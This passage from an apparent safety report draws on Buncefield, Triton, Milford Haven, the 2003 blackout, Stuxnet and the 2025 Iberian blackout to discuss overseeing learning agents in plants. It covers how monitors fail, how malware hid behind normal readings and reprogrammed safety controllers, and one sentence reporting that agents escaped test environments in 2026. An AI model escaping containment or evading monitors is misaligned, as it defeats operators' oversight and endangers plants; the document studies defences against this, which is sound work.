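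Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever on it, which made the alarm circuit respond as if the tank were full. They then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. The lever could also go down, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so that other customers could use it to detect a low level. On Tank 912 the lower position had no use and disabled the switch.

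TAV did not make clear that the padlock was essential. Motherwell's staff, who installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could fall by itself, or a technician could leave it down.

A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a successful test and then leave the switch unable to work. PFD estimates assume that a safety function works just after a successful test, but at Buncefield the test could disable the switch. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes that maintenance tests had shown the switch to be working while operating staff said it was not. The test also bypassed the floating lid, so it didn't check whether the lid would trigger the switch.

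The switch was disabled before it was needed, but its behaviour didn't reveal this because a working switch also does nothing until the tank is full. The first unmistakable sign of the failure was petrol running down the side of the tank.

### Why two protections were weaker than they looked

The gauge and the switch had different sensors, but the same people looked after both. Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch. Fault records were poor for both, and managers paid too little attention to either. The Competent Authority found that the gauge's failings made the site depend more on the switch, and that the switch's frequent outages made the site depend more on the gauge. Managers never examined the two weaknesses together.

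By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use for about three months before Motherwell fitted the new one. A busy neighbouring tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch. The site's safety report required a formal review when critical equipment was replaced, but nobody did one for the new switch. A review might have revealed that the new switch had a different design and could fail in a different way.

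The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. The walls built to contain a spill leaked at the joints, and staff had seen leaks in one of them before the accident.

Independent audits had not prevented any of this. They checked whether the site had management systems, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked. A contractor evaluation covered personal protection on site but not technical ability. The workload also made it harder for supervisors to notice problems. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and some supervisors worked 84 hours in seven days.

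The courts convicted five companies. HSE's *Buncefield response*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the combined fines and costs at almost £10 million, although the figures in the Competent Authority's list add up to about £8.4 million. Total, the oil company that ran the site, was fined £2.6 million, while the suppliers, TAV and Motherwell, were fined £1,000 each. The suppliers' small fines do not reflect how much their mistakes contributed to the accident. The site's operator had relied on them to understand a device that its own staff did not.

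#### Separation was only part of the remedy

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for automatic protection against overfilling that is "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system". An industry task group had not required this protection to be automatic. The Board also wanted the site receiving the fuel to have the final say in stopping a delivery, and the effects further up the pipeline to be dealt with.

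The switch on Tank 912 already had its own sensor and needed no human response. Separation keeps a fault in the controller from disabling the safety system, but this switch was disabled because its padlock was missing, and a better separated switch without the padlock would have failed as well. The Board also recommended that operators review how they test overfill protection and how they approve changes to equipment, and this matters at least as much as separation.

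### How intruders reached a refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the controllers covered burners and sulphur recovery, where a failure could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

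The Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports, found that the intruders had entered through a poorly configured firewall and were inside the company's office network by May 2017. From that network they reached an engineering workstation in the refinery's ordinary control system, and that workstation was connected to the safety controllers. The controllers were separate equipment with their own logic, but a chain of network connections linked them to the internet.

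Each controller also had a physical key switch that prevented intruders from changing its program over the network unless the key was in the "program" position. Dark Reading reports that some of the controllers were already running in that position. The energy news outlet E&E News investigated the attack and found that the intruders could overwrite only those controllers. The manufacturer's instructions were never to leave the key in that position. An engineer who expects to make another change soon may find it convenient to leave it there, but the public accounts do not explain why this happened at Petro Rabigh.

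#### The June shutdown

On 2 June 2017, the intruders' software caused one safety controller to shut down, and refinery operations stopped. The process had seemed normal. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests at the site and took the controller to a laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. The Idaho National Laboratory reports that engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure and that operations resumed after seven days. The intruders kept their access for another nine weeks.

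E&E News reports that analysts regard the June investigation as a missed opportunity. The Idaho study lists 41 signs that the intruders' activity could have produced before the final shutdown, and rates 14 of them as relatively likely to be noticed. These judgements were made in hindsight. Safety equipment sometimes breaks down, and engineers in June 2017 had little reason to expect software written to attack it. But the investigation was too narrow. The specialists examined the controller that had tripped, and engineers found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations only when they searched more widely after the second shutdown.

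#### The August shutdown

At 19:43 on 4 August, six safety controllers started another emergency shutdown. Control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the owner called in a team from Saudi Aramco, one of its shareholders, and the team found the malicious software.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in that software, which caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant in a safe state. The Idaho study adds that a check between the controllers' redundant processing units had failed.

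The refinery stayed shut for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, according to the Idaho study. That looks low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so the figure may cover only some of the losses. The Idaho study describes a complete shutdown, but E&E News describes a partial one.

#### What the intruders wanted

U.S. prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the conspirators designed the software to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The British government reached a similar view when it imposed sanctions on the institute. In its reasons, reprinted in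 the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022), it describes the shutdown as apparently accidental and states that the institute was trying to cause a highly dangerous physical event, possibly an explosion.

E&E News is more cautious. Its sources did not know the intruders' ultimate goal, but thought they meant to keep their access and wait. None of these accounts suggests that the intruders wanted the plant to shut down in August.

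Disabling the safety system would not have caused an explosion by itself, according to a US government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). Safety systems do not control the process, so a process running correctly will keep running correctly when its safety system stops working. The danger comes when something also disturbs the process. The US analysts had a second piece of malicious software in mind, but a broken pump or a learning agent that chose a bad set point would disturb it too.

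### Neglect, attack and a safe shutdown

Buncefield and Petro Rabigh both had independent protection only on paper, though nobody attacked Buncefield and the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh had not broken down. An engineering drawing would have shown that the high-level switch had its own sensor and the Triconex controllers had their own logic, but not that a padlock was missing or that someone had left a key in the wrong position.

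Both sites also stopped investigating early warnings once the equipment returned to normal, before anyone had found the cause. Staff at Buncefield considered the gauge repaired whenever it moved again, and engineers at Petro Rabigh considered the June problem solved when the plant restarted.

The very different outcomes count in favour of the safety controllers. Twice, with malicious software already on them, they responded to an internal fault by shutting the plant down. The FBI credits the automatic shutdown and the discovery that followed with keeping the attack from having its full effect. Engineers call such equipment fail-safe because its faults tend to cause a shutdown. The Buncefield switch, with its lever down, instead left the valves open and gave no warning.

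But the shutdowns happened because the intruders had made mistakes. Without those bugs, their software might have stayed hidden, leaving the refinery with a safety system that appeared to work but could not act, much like Buncefield's. Petro Rabigh is good evidence for building controllers that shut down when their own checks disagree, but much weaker evidence that a safety system will protect a plant once somebody can rewrite it.

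### Keeping an agent out of the safety system

The investigators wrote about gauges, contractors and intruders. Applying their findings to learning agents is an inference, but most of it requires only small changes to existing advice.

An agent that controls the process should not be able to change the safety logic. The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and to keep the workstations that program them off every other network. It also recommends auditing the physical keys and displaying an alarm to operators whenever a key is in the program position. A plant that followed all of this advice could install an agent in its ordinary control system without giving it a path to the safety controllers. If one workstation can reach both the control system and the safety controllers, as at Petro Rabigh, an agent running on it may have such a path even though nobody intended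 it.

Software permissions are a weaker barrier than a missing cable or a key in an engineer's pocket, which work regardless of what the agent does. The intruders at Petro Rabigh used stolen login details, which the network accepted as genuine. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels. That had no apparent bearing on the accident, but an agent given a supervisor's account there could have done the same. AI companies disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had got out of test environments, so keeping an agent separate from the safety system should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

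Isolation is inconvenient because engineers must go to the equipment to change the safety program. This should be tolerable, since changes ought to be rare and need a review anyway. Engineers can still have a language model draft safety logic on a separate computer, as long as they review the draft and carry it to the isolated workstation themselves.

Relying on software updates instead would leave some plants exposed for a long time. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in the affected controllers in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

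### Separate sensors, and who may read them

An agent filling Tank 912 from the gauge's reading would have made the same mistake as the human operators and kept filling, because the gauge showed a steady level below the limit. A bound on the agent's actions would not have helped if it relied on the same gauge. The safety system therefore needs its own sensor, and someone has to check that the sensor still works.

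The FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. The gateway stops an agent from writing to the safety system, but if the agent uses the safety system's thermometer to choose its actions, the agent and the safety system again depend on the same sensor.

A plant can avoid this by using the safety readings only for comparison. Ordinary software compares the control sensor's reading with the safety sensor's and alerts the operators if they differ by more than a set amount. The agent never receives the safety reading. On a tank, the same software could compare the rise in level with the volume delivered. A learned model might pick up subtler disagreements, but a simple rule would have caught the frozen gauge at Buncefield within minutes, provided the site had a flow reading.

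### Testing the switch and the stop button

A proof test of a high-level switch should include the float or lid as well as the alarm circuit. The person doing the test should then confirm that the equipment is back in service, ideally with a colleague checking. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below horizontal. This was a better remedy than another instruction because the switch no longer depended on a technician remembering the padlock.

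If the design cannot prevent a safety system from being disabled, the control room should at least be able to see when it is. The alarm for a key left in the program position does this for a safety controller. Plants often need to bypass a safety function briefly during maintenance, and a bypass that expires after a few hours is less likely to stay in place after the work is done.

Operators should test the agent's own off switch in the same way. Buncefield's supervisors had a red stop button on their screen that did nothing, and they could have gone on believing it worked until they pressed it. Operators should press the agent's stop button at a planned time and watch the equipment as well as the screen, to confirm that the valve no longer responds to the agent and that the ordinary controller has taken over. They should repeat the test after installing a new version of the agent or changing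 the network. They should also check whether the old test still fits, since the replacement switch at Buncefield needed a different test procedure from its predecessor.

### When the safety system acts and nobody knows why

When a safety system shuts down a plant that appears to be running normally, either it has detected something the operators missed or it has developed a fault. The June shutdown at Petro Rabigh was due to a fault caused by attackers. Plants should record an unexplained shutdown separately from an ordinary demand, in which the process did cross a limit, and keep the case open until evidence supports an explanation. They should record the cause as "mechanical failure" only if someone has found the failed part.

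An agent makes these events harder to interpret. If the safety system trips an hour after the agent tried an unusual combination of settings, engineers may blame the agent and overlook an intruder, or they may blame an intruder for a trip the agent caused. An agent might also push the process across a limit so briefly that the historian samples too slowly to record it, and engineers would then conclude that the safety controller was faulty. To tell these cases apart, they need the agent's commands, the safety system's own readings and the network traffic, all with reliable timestamps.

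They also need unaltered records. E&E News reports that when the intruders realised they had been discovered, they deleted traces of their software from the engineering workstations. Logs of an agent's actions should therefore go to a computer where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them, and where the plant's ordinary accounts cannot edit them.

A different team should carry out at least part of the investigation. In June the manufacturer of the safety controller examined its own product, and nobody seems to have asked whether something else on the network had affected it. A learning agent's supplier knows the agent best and should take part, but its engineers are likewise likely to look for faults in the agent and may not think to check the safety network.

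A plant can restart before anyone has explained a trip if it runs under conventional control, with the agent disconnected and the safety controllers isolated from every other network, and if staff have first replaced any suspect controller and checked that all the keys are in the "run" position. Owners will want this option because some causes are never found and each day of lost production is expensive. At Petro Rabigh, isolating the controllers and checking the keys would have closed the intruders' known route to the safety controllers in June, even while everyone still believed that the fault was mechanical.

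## How much people can monitor: Milford Haven 1994, the 2003 blackout and Stuxnet

A safety instrumented system acts only when a process crosses a limit. Before that, a plant relies on people to notice trouble, and official advice on AI in plants is often to keep a human in the loop. Operators have missed trouble for different reasons. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, they received more alarms than they could read. In 2003, operators in an Ohio control room received no alarms because the alarm software had stopped. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, malicious software called Stuxnet hid its effects by showing operators normal readings. None of these cases involved a learning agent, so any lessons for agents are inferences.

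### Milford Haven: an alarm every 2.4 seconds

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept the catalytic cracker running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes what followed. The outlet valve of one vessel was closed, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel until it filled and overflowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle the liquid. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

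Writers on alarm design often quote 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE gives no count in its summary, but finds that operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms.

Fewer alarms might not have been enough to prevent the accident, because the screens gave no overview of the process and the reading for the valve was wrong. Comparing what went into the vessel with what came out could have exposed the fault, as at Buncefield eleven years later, but nobody can make that comparison while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

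A plant's operators could decide in advance to disconnect a learning agent whenever there is a burst of alarms. The plant would then need an automatic controller to take over, because handing 200 loops back to people who are already overwhelmed would make things worse.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles their figures. In steady operation, each operator should average about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. An average above two per ten minutes is poor. During an upset, the target is no more than ten alarms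 in any ten minutes. A higher rate is an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in alarm floods.

| Situation | Alarms per operator console in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Target average | About 1 |
| Average that counts as poor | More than 2 |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 |
| One incident at the Longford gas plant, Australia (whole control room) | About 120 |
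| Last 11 minutes at Milford Haven (whole control room) | 250 |

These benchmarks are rules of thumb. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. The EEMUA figures here come from the guide's third edition. The fourth is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Many plants have far exceeded recommended alarm rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. At Longford, where explosions killed two people in September 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. The Energy Institute warns that people facing as few as ten alarms a minute will soon abandon the alarm list and look for the cause another way.

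A good daily average can also be misleading. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they are most needed. Anyone testing a learning agent should therefore count the alarms that reach the operator during simulated faults as well as on an ordinary day.

### Ohio: 88 minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some places had no electricity for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy ran its grid with an energy management system, software that collects readings and raises alarms.

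The alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14. Correct readings kept arriving, and an operator could have found them by searching the right screens, but no alarm alerted operators to changes. The system also had no way to warn them that the alarm program had failed. At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could now take up to 59 seconds.

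Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who started repairs without telling the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. Its diagnostic checks showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in.

Meanwhile, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

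#### The telephone calls

People outside the control room noticed some of this. At 14:32 the neighbouring company AEP called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the operator replied that without an alarm there was no problem to see. Because FirstEnergy had no alarm, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own correct evidence as a "fluke".

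More calls followed, including reports of voltage spikes from the Perry nuclear plant. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The Task Force treats this as the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure. The western desk's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

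According to the Task Force's modelling, deliberately disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, from tripping. That line tripped at about 16:06, and the wider cascade followed within minutes. Operators in Spain and Portugal had far less time to act in April 2025.

#### Software or management?

NERC is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. It does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. The Task Force's findings support much of this. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before. Operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers told them. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and no wall map showed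 which lines were out.

But better teamwork would have made up for a gap in the software, and leaving out an alarm to warn that the alarms had failed was also somebody's decision. Operators who watch a learning agent through monitoring software likewise cannot tell from a lack of alarms whether the agent is behaving well or the monitor has stopped.

### Stuxnet: normal readings and broken machines

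Natanz enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, since badly made parts could also have been responsible. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

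According to *A Fierce Domain*, Stuxnet ran undetected at Natanz for over a year, sending both the operators and the plant's digital failsafe systems data indicating that the centrifuges were working perfectly. Albright and colleagues were less sure about the safety systems, and thought that some outside Stuxnet's control might have limited the damage.

A shorter alarm list or a more attentive operator would not have helped if the readings themselves were false. The damage was also easy to mistake for ordinary wear. Up to 10% of these centrifuges, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak, could fail in a normal year. The plant lost roughly that many in a few months. Its output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, so a manager who watched only production would have seen an improvement. Similarly, an agent judged only on energy savings could wear out pumps while its score went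 up.

The physical count of machines was harder to falsify because it did not pass through the control software. Operators of a learning agent can make a similar but slow check by reading maintenance records and spare-part orders and walking round the plant. They need this check even without an attacker, because an error in a soft sensor can also make a failing process look normal.

### The ironies of automation

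In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers often see operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, usually handling rare and abnormal situations.

Automation also removes the practice that would prepare people for those situations. A skilled operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like a beginner when they have to take over, which is when the process needs unusual handling. They also lack a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually controlled plants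 sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If an owner installs a computer because it can process more factors than a person, and do so faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the judgement that the computer was meant to improve on.

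Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed rules, so an engineer could check their decisions against those rules afterwards. Her argument is stronger for learning agents, because a trained network has no written rules to check against.

#### What experiments have found

Direct measurements of operators supervising learning agents are still scarce, and the AI4REALNET project's report contained none. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents in office work, but it offers no measurements either. Much of the available evidence therefore concerns older automation.

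In one experiment Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. A third study found that operators let the computer do most of the work when the workload was light and overrode it more often when the workload was heavy. If that holds for learning agents, people will intervene most when they have the least time to think. Some of these studies involved pilots, and all are more than forty years old, so they are more useful for deciding what a plant should test than for predicting the results.

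*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people work only as a liability. It argues that this variation is indispensable and that few of the usual human-factors solutions would work without it. The Ohio calls give this some support. The Perry operator kept phoning as conditions worsened, although no procedure could have described that afternoon in advance. An operator whose only task is to accept or reject an agent's proposals has little room for such initiative.

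### Reviewing 57,600 actions a day

An agent that adjusts 200 control loops every five minutes takes 57,600 actions a day, more than three times as many as operators at Yokkaichi would have reviewed in six months. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, reviewing one day's actions takes 480 hours, so twenty people would have to be reviewing at all times. One person working around the clock would have 1.5 seconds per action.

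These inputs are illustrative, but more generous ones do not help much. If the agents acted only every 15 minutes and each review took ten seconds, the reviews would still take about 53 hours a day.

People could approve plans instead of single actions. If the agent submitted one plan an hour for all 200 loops, and each took ten minutes to review, the work would fall to four hours a day. Bainbridge similarly argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it must use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. With hourly plans, the agent could no longer respond to changes within the hour, and might lose much of the saving it was installed to achieve. The reviewer would also see the intended settings but not how the process responded to them.

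#### Why most warnings would be false

An automatic monitor could check every action and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe, or 5.76 a day. A monitor that catches 99% of these raises 5.7 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 57,594 actions, it raises about 576 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is correct is:

5.7 / (5.7 + 576) ≈ 1%

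The person therefore receives about 580 alarms a day, of which 99% are false. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes just under five hours, which is manageable for someone with no other duties. Attention is the bigger problem, because the load is four times the benchmark average and comes on top of the plant's own alarms. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system supplier Emerson, recommends action above 432 alarms a day. At Longford, operators had learned to ignore 300 to 400 alarms a day.

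If the reviewer, used to false alarms, dismissed one correct alarm in five, about 416 unsafe actions a year would get through, while the monitor itself would miss only about 21. The owner would therefore prevent more unsafe actions by improving the review than by buying a more sensitive monitor.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms, but at a price:

| Monitoring arrangement | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions flagged | Alarms a day | False | Unsafe actions missed a year |
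|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 99% | 1% | 582 | 99% | 21 |
| Same monitor with a higher threshold | 90% | 0.1% | 63 | 92% | 210 |
| Two monitors that must agree | 98% | 0.01% | 11 | 50% | 42 |

The figures for the higher threshold are assumed. The last row follows from the first only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both learned from the same records.

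The alarms would also arrive in bursts. If one faulty sensor made the agent's actions on 40 loops look suspicious, the monitor would raise 40 alarms in a single five-minute cycle. Grouping them by cause would help if the software could identify the cause.

### Ways to reduce the load

#### Sampling

Random sampling is a poor way to stop individual mistakes. Reviewing a random 1% of actions would take about 4.8 hours a day, almost as long as reviewing all of the original monitor's alarms. It would find an unsafe action only about once in 17 days, usually after the action had taken effect.

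Random sampling is better for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, because it includes actions that the monitor considered safe. To rule out a rate above one unsafe action in 10,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find none unsafe. At 576 a day, that takes 52 days, which is too long for an agent that the plant retrains every month.

Reviewers who sample single actions also miss harmful sequences, since each step may look reasonable by itself. They could instead sample whole hours of operation, together with the readings that followed, but they would still miss any danger they did not recognise.

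#### Review by exception

Under review by exception, the agent acts freely within agreed limits and a person reviews only the cases outside them. This can reduce that person's work to a few decisions a day, but no one reviews what the agent does within the limits.

A rule might send any change of more than 1 °C in the example reactor's set point to an operator. An agent that raises the set point by 0.1 °C every five minutes could still move it from 80 to 85 °C in just over four hours without triggering a review. Measuring the change from the last value that a person approved would prevent this. Slow trends in the equipment are harder to detect. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If deposits build up in the cooling jacket, the agent may hold the temperature at its set point by opening the valve a little further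 each week. The rule should therefore cover unusual control settings, such as a valve that is nearly always wide open, as well as unusual results.

#### Alarm rationalisation

In alarm rationalisation, a team reviews which alarms a plant needs, what each one means and how urgent it is. A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant may be able to start with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily.

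In one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, from about one a minute to roughly seven every ten minutes, which was still well above the benchmark.

Removing more alarms also has risks. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean reducing alarms by an order of magnitude, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. An alarm that was useless under the old controller may also become important when an agent runs the process differently. The team should review its deletions when the plant installs an agent,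 and again if the agent's operating range changes. Rationalisation cannot help with a danger that has no alarm, and it would not have helped in Ohio once the alarm program had stalled.

#### Automated monitors

Software does not tire after half an hour, so it can detect rare events better than a person can. But it misses whatever its designers or its training data left out, as well as any fault in the readings it shares with the agent. If Stuxnet did send false data to the failsafe systems at Natanz, a second program reading the same data would have missed the attack too, so at least one monitor needs its own sensor.

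Someone also has to notice when the monitor fails. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, twenty years before the Ohio blackout. Such an alarm can check the wrong thing. At the 15:08 restart, the diagnostics confirmed that the alarm program was running, even though it was producing no alarms. A better test would feed a harmless, known fault into the monitor at regular intervals and check that a warning appears on the operator's screen. The warning should be clearly labelled as a test, because operators who keep discovering that warnings were staged may stop trusting them. If the test warning does not appear, a separate device should sound an alarm that both the control room and the IT staff can hear.

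Reliable monitors would leave operators with even less to do between emergencies, and so less practice. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impossible. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Plant managers who count the wages saved by an agent should subtract the cost of this practice and training.

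## How local actions became a blackout: Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spain's grid separated from the rest of Europe 24 seconds after the first large group of generators disconnected, whereas operators in Ohio in 2003 had about an hour between the loss of the first major power line and the wider cascade. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, reports that the blackout affected about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and parts of France. Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

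In this blackout, and in a sudden loss of data-centre load in Virginia in July 2024, many automatic devices responded to their own readings as they were set to, and nobody had planned for the combined result. That makes both events relevant to overseeing learning agents, although AI caused neither.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, and their final report appeared in March 2026. The panel's briefing on the report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, with no single root cause.

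### Voltage, reactive power and overvoltage protection

Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* compares voltage to the pressure in a network of water pipes. If voltage is too low, power does not flow properly, and if it is too high, it can damage equipment. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV).

Voltage depends largely on reactive power. The current in a grid reverses direction many times a second, and some of the power only flows back and forth, building up and releasing the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. This is reactive power, measured in MVAr. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a power station in northern Spain can do little about high voltage in the south-west.

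A power line both absorbs and supplies reactive power. The net amount it absorbs is roughly:

Q = X · I² − B · V²

*I* is the current, *V* is the voltage, and *X* and *B* are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a busy line absorbs 40 MVAr through the first term and supplies 30 through the second, so it absorbs 10 overall. If the current halves, the first term falls to 10, and the line supplies 20 MVAr overall. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

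Operators can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Conventional generators can adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes. If the voltage still rises too far, overvoltage protection disconnects equipment to prevent damage. A relay measures the voltage and triggers the disconnection when the voltage exceeds a set threshold, either at once or after a delay.

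### A sunny morning with few voltage controllers

Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, much of it from the south-west. Bialek reports that only ten conventional power stations were providing automatic voltage control and that few of them were near the main wind and solar areas. A plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Another plant replaced it overnight, according to the panel's slides on its earlier factual report, ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). After security assessments in the morning, the Spanish grid operator concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

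Wind and solar plants can control voltage too, but Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor. This keeps a plant's reactive power in proportion to its output, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces. If it reduces its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, even when the voltage is already too high. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish grid operator had identified this weakness and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

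Several conventional generators also failed to meet the requirement that their reactive power match a reference value at least 75% of the time, and there was no financial penalty for falling short.

#### Countermeasures that raised the voltage

Just after noon, power flows and voltages began to swing. Investigators linked the first oscillation, at 0.63 Hz (one cycle about every 1.6 seconds), to the controls of a renewable plant. The second, at about 0.2 Hz, was a familiar slow swing between distant parts of the European grid.

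Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol to reconnect lines, reduce exports from Spain to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. The panel found that this damped the oscillations. But EPRI, a US research institute, calculated almost no damping while the oscillations lasted, and argues in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that starting generators with suitable stabilising equipment generally works better than reconnecting lines. Iberdrola and Endesa, electricity companies with power stations in Spain, paid for the review, and both have an interest in how much responsibility falls on the grid operator.

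The sources agree that the measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines supplied reactive power, and lower exports reduced the current in the lines already in use. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Each step was a reasonable response to the immediate problem, and at 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits.

### Eighty-four seconds

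| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
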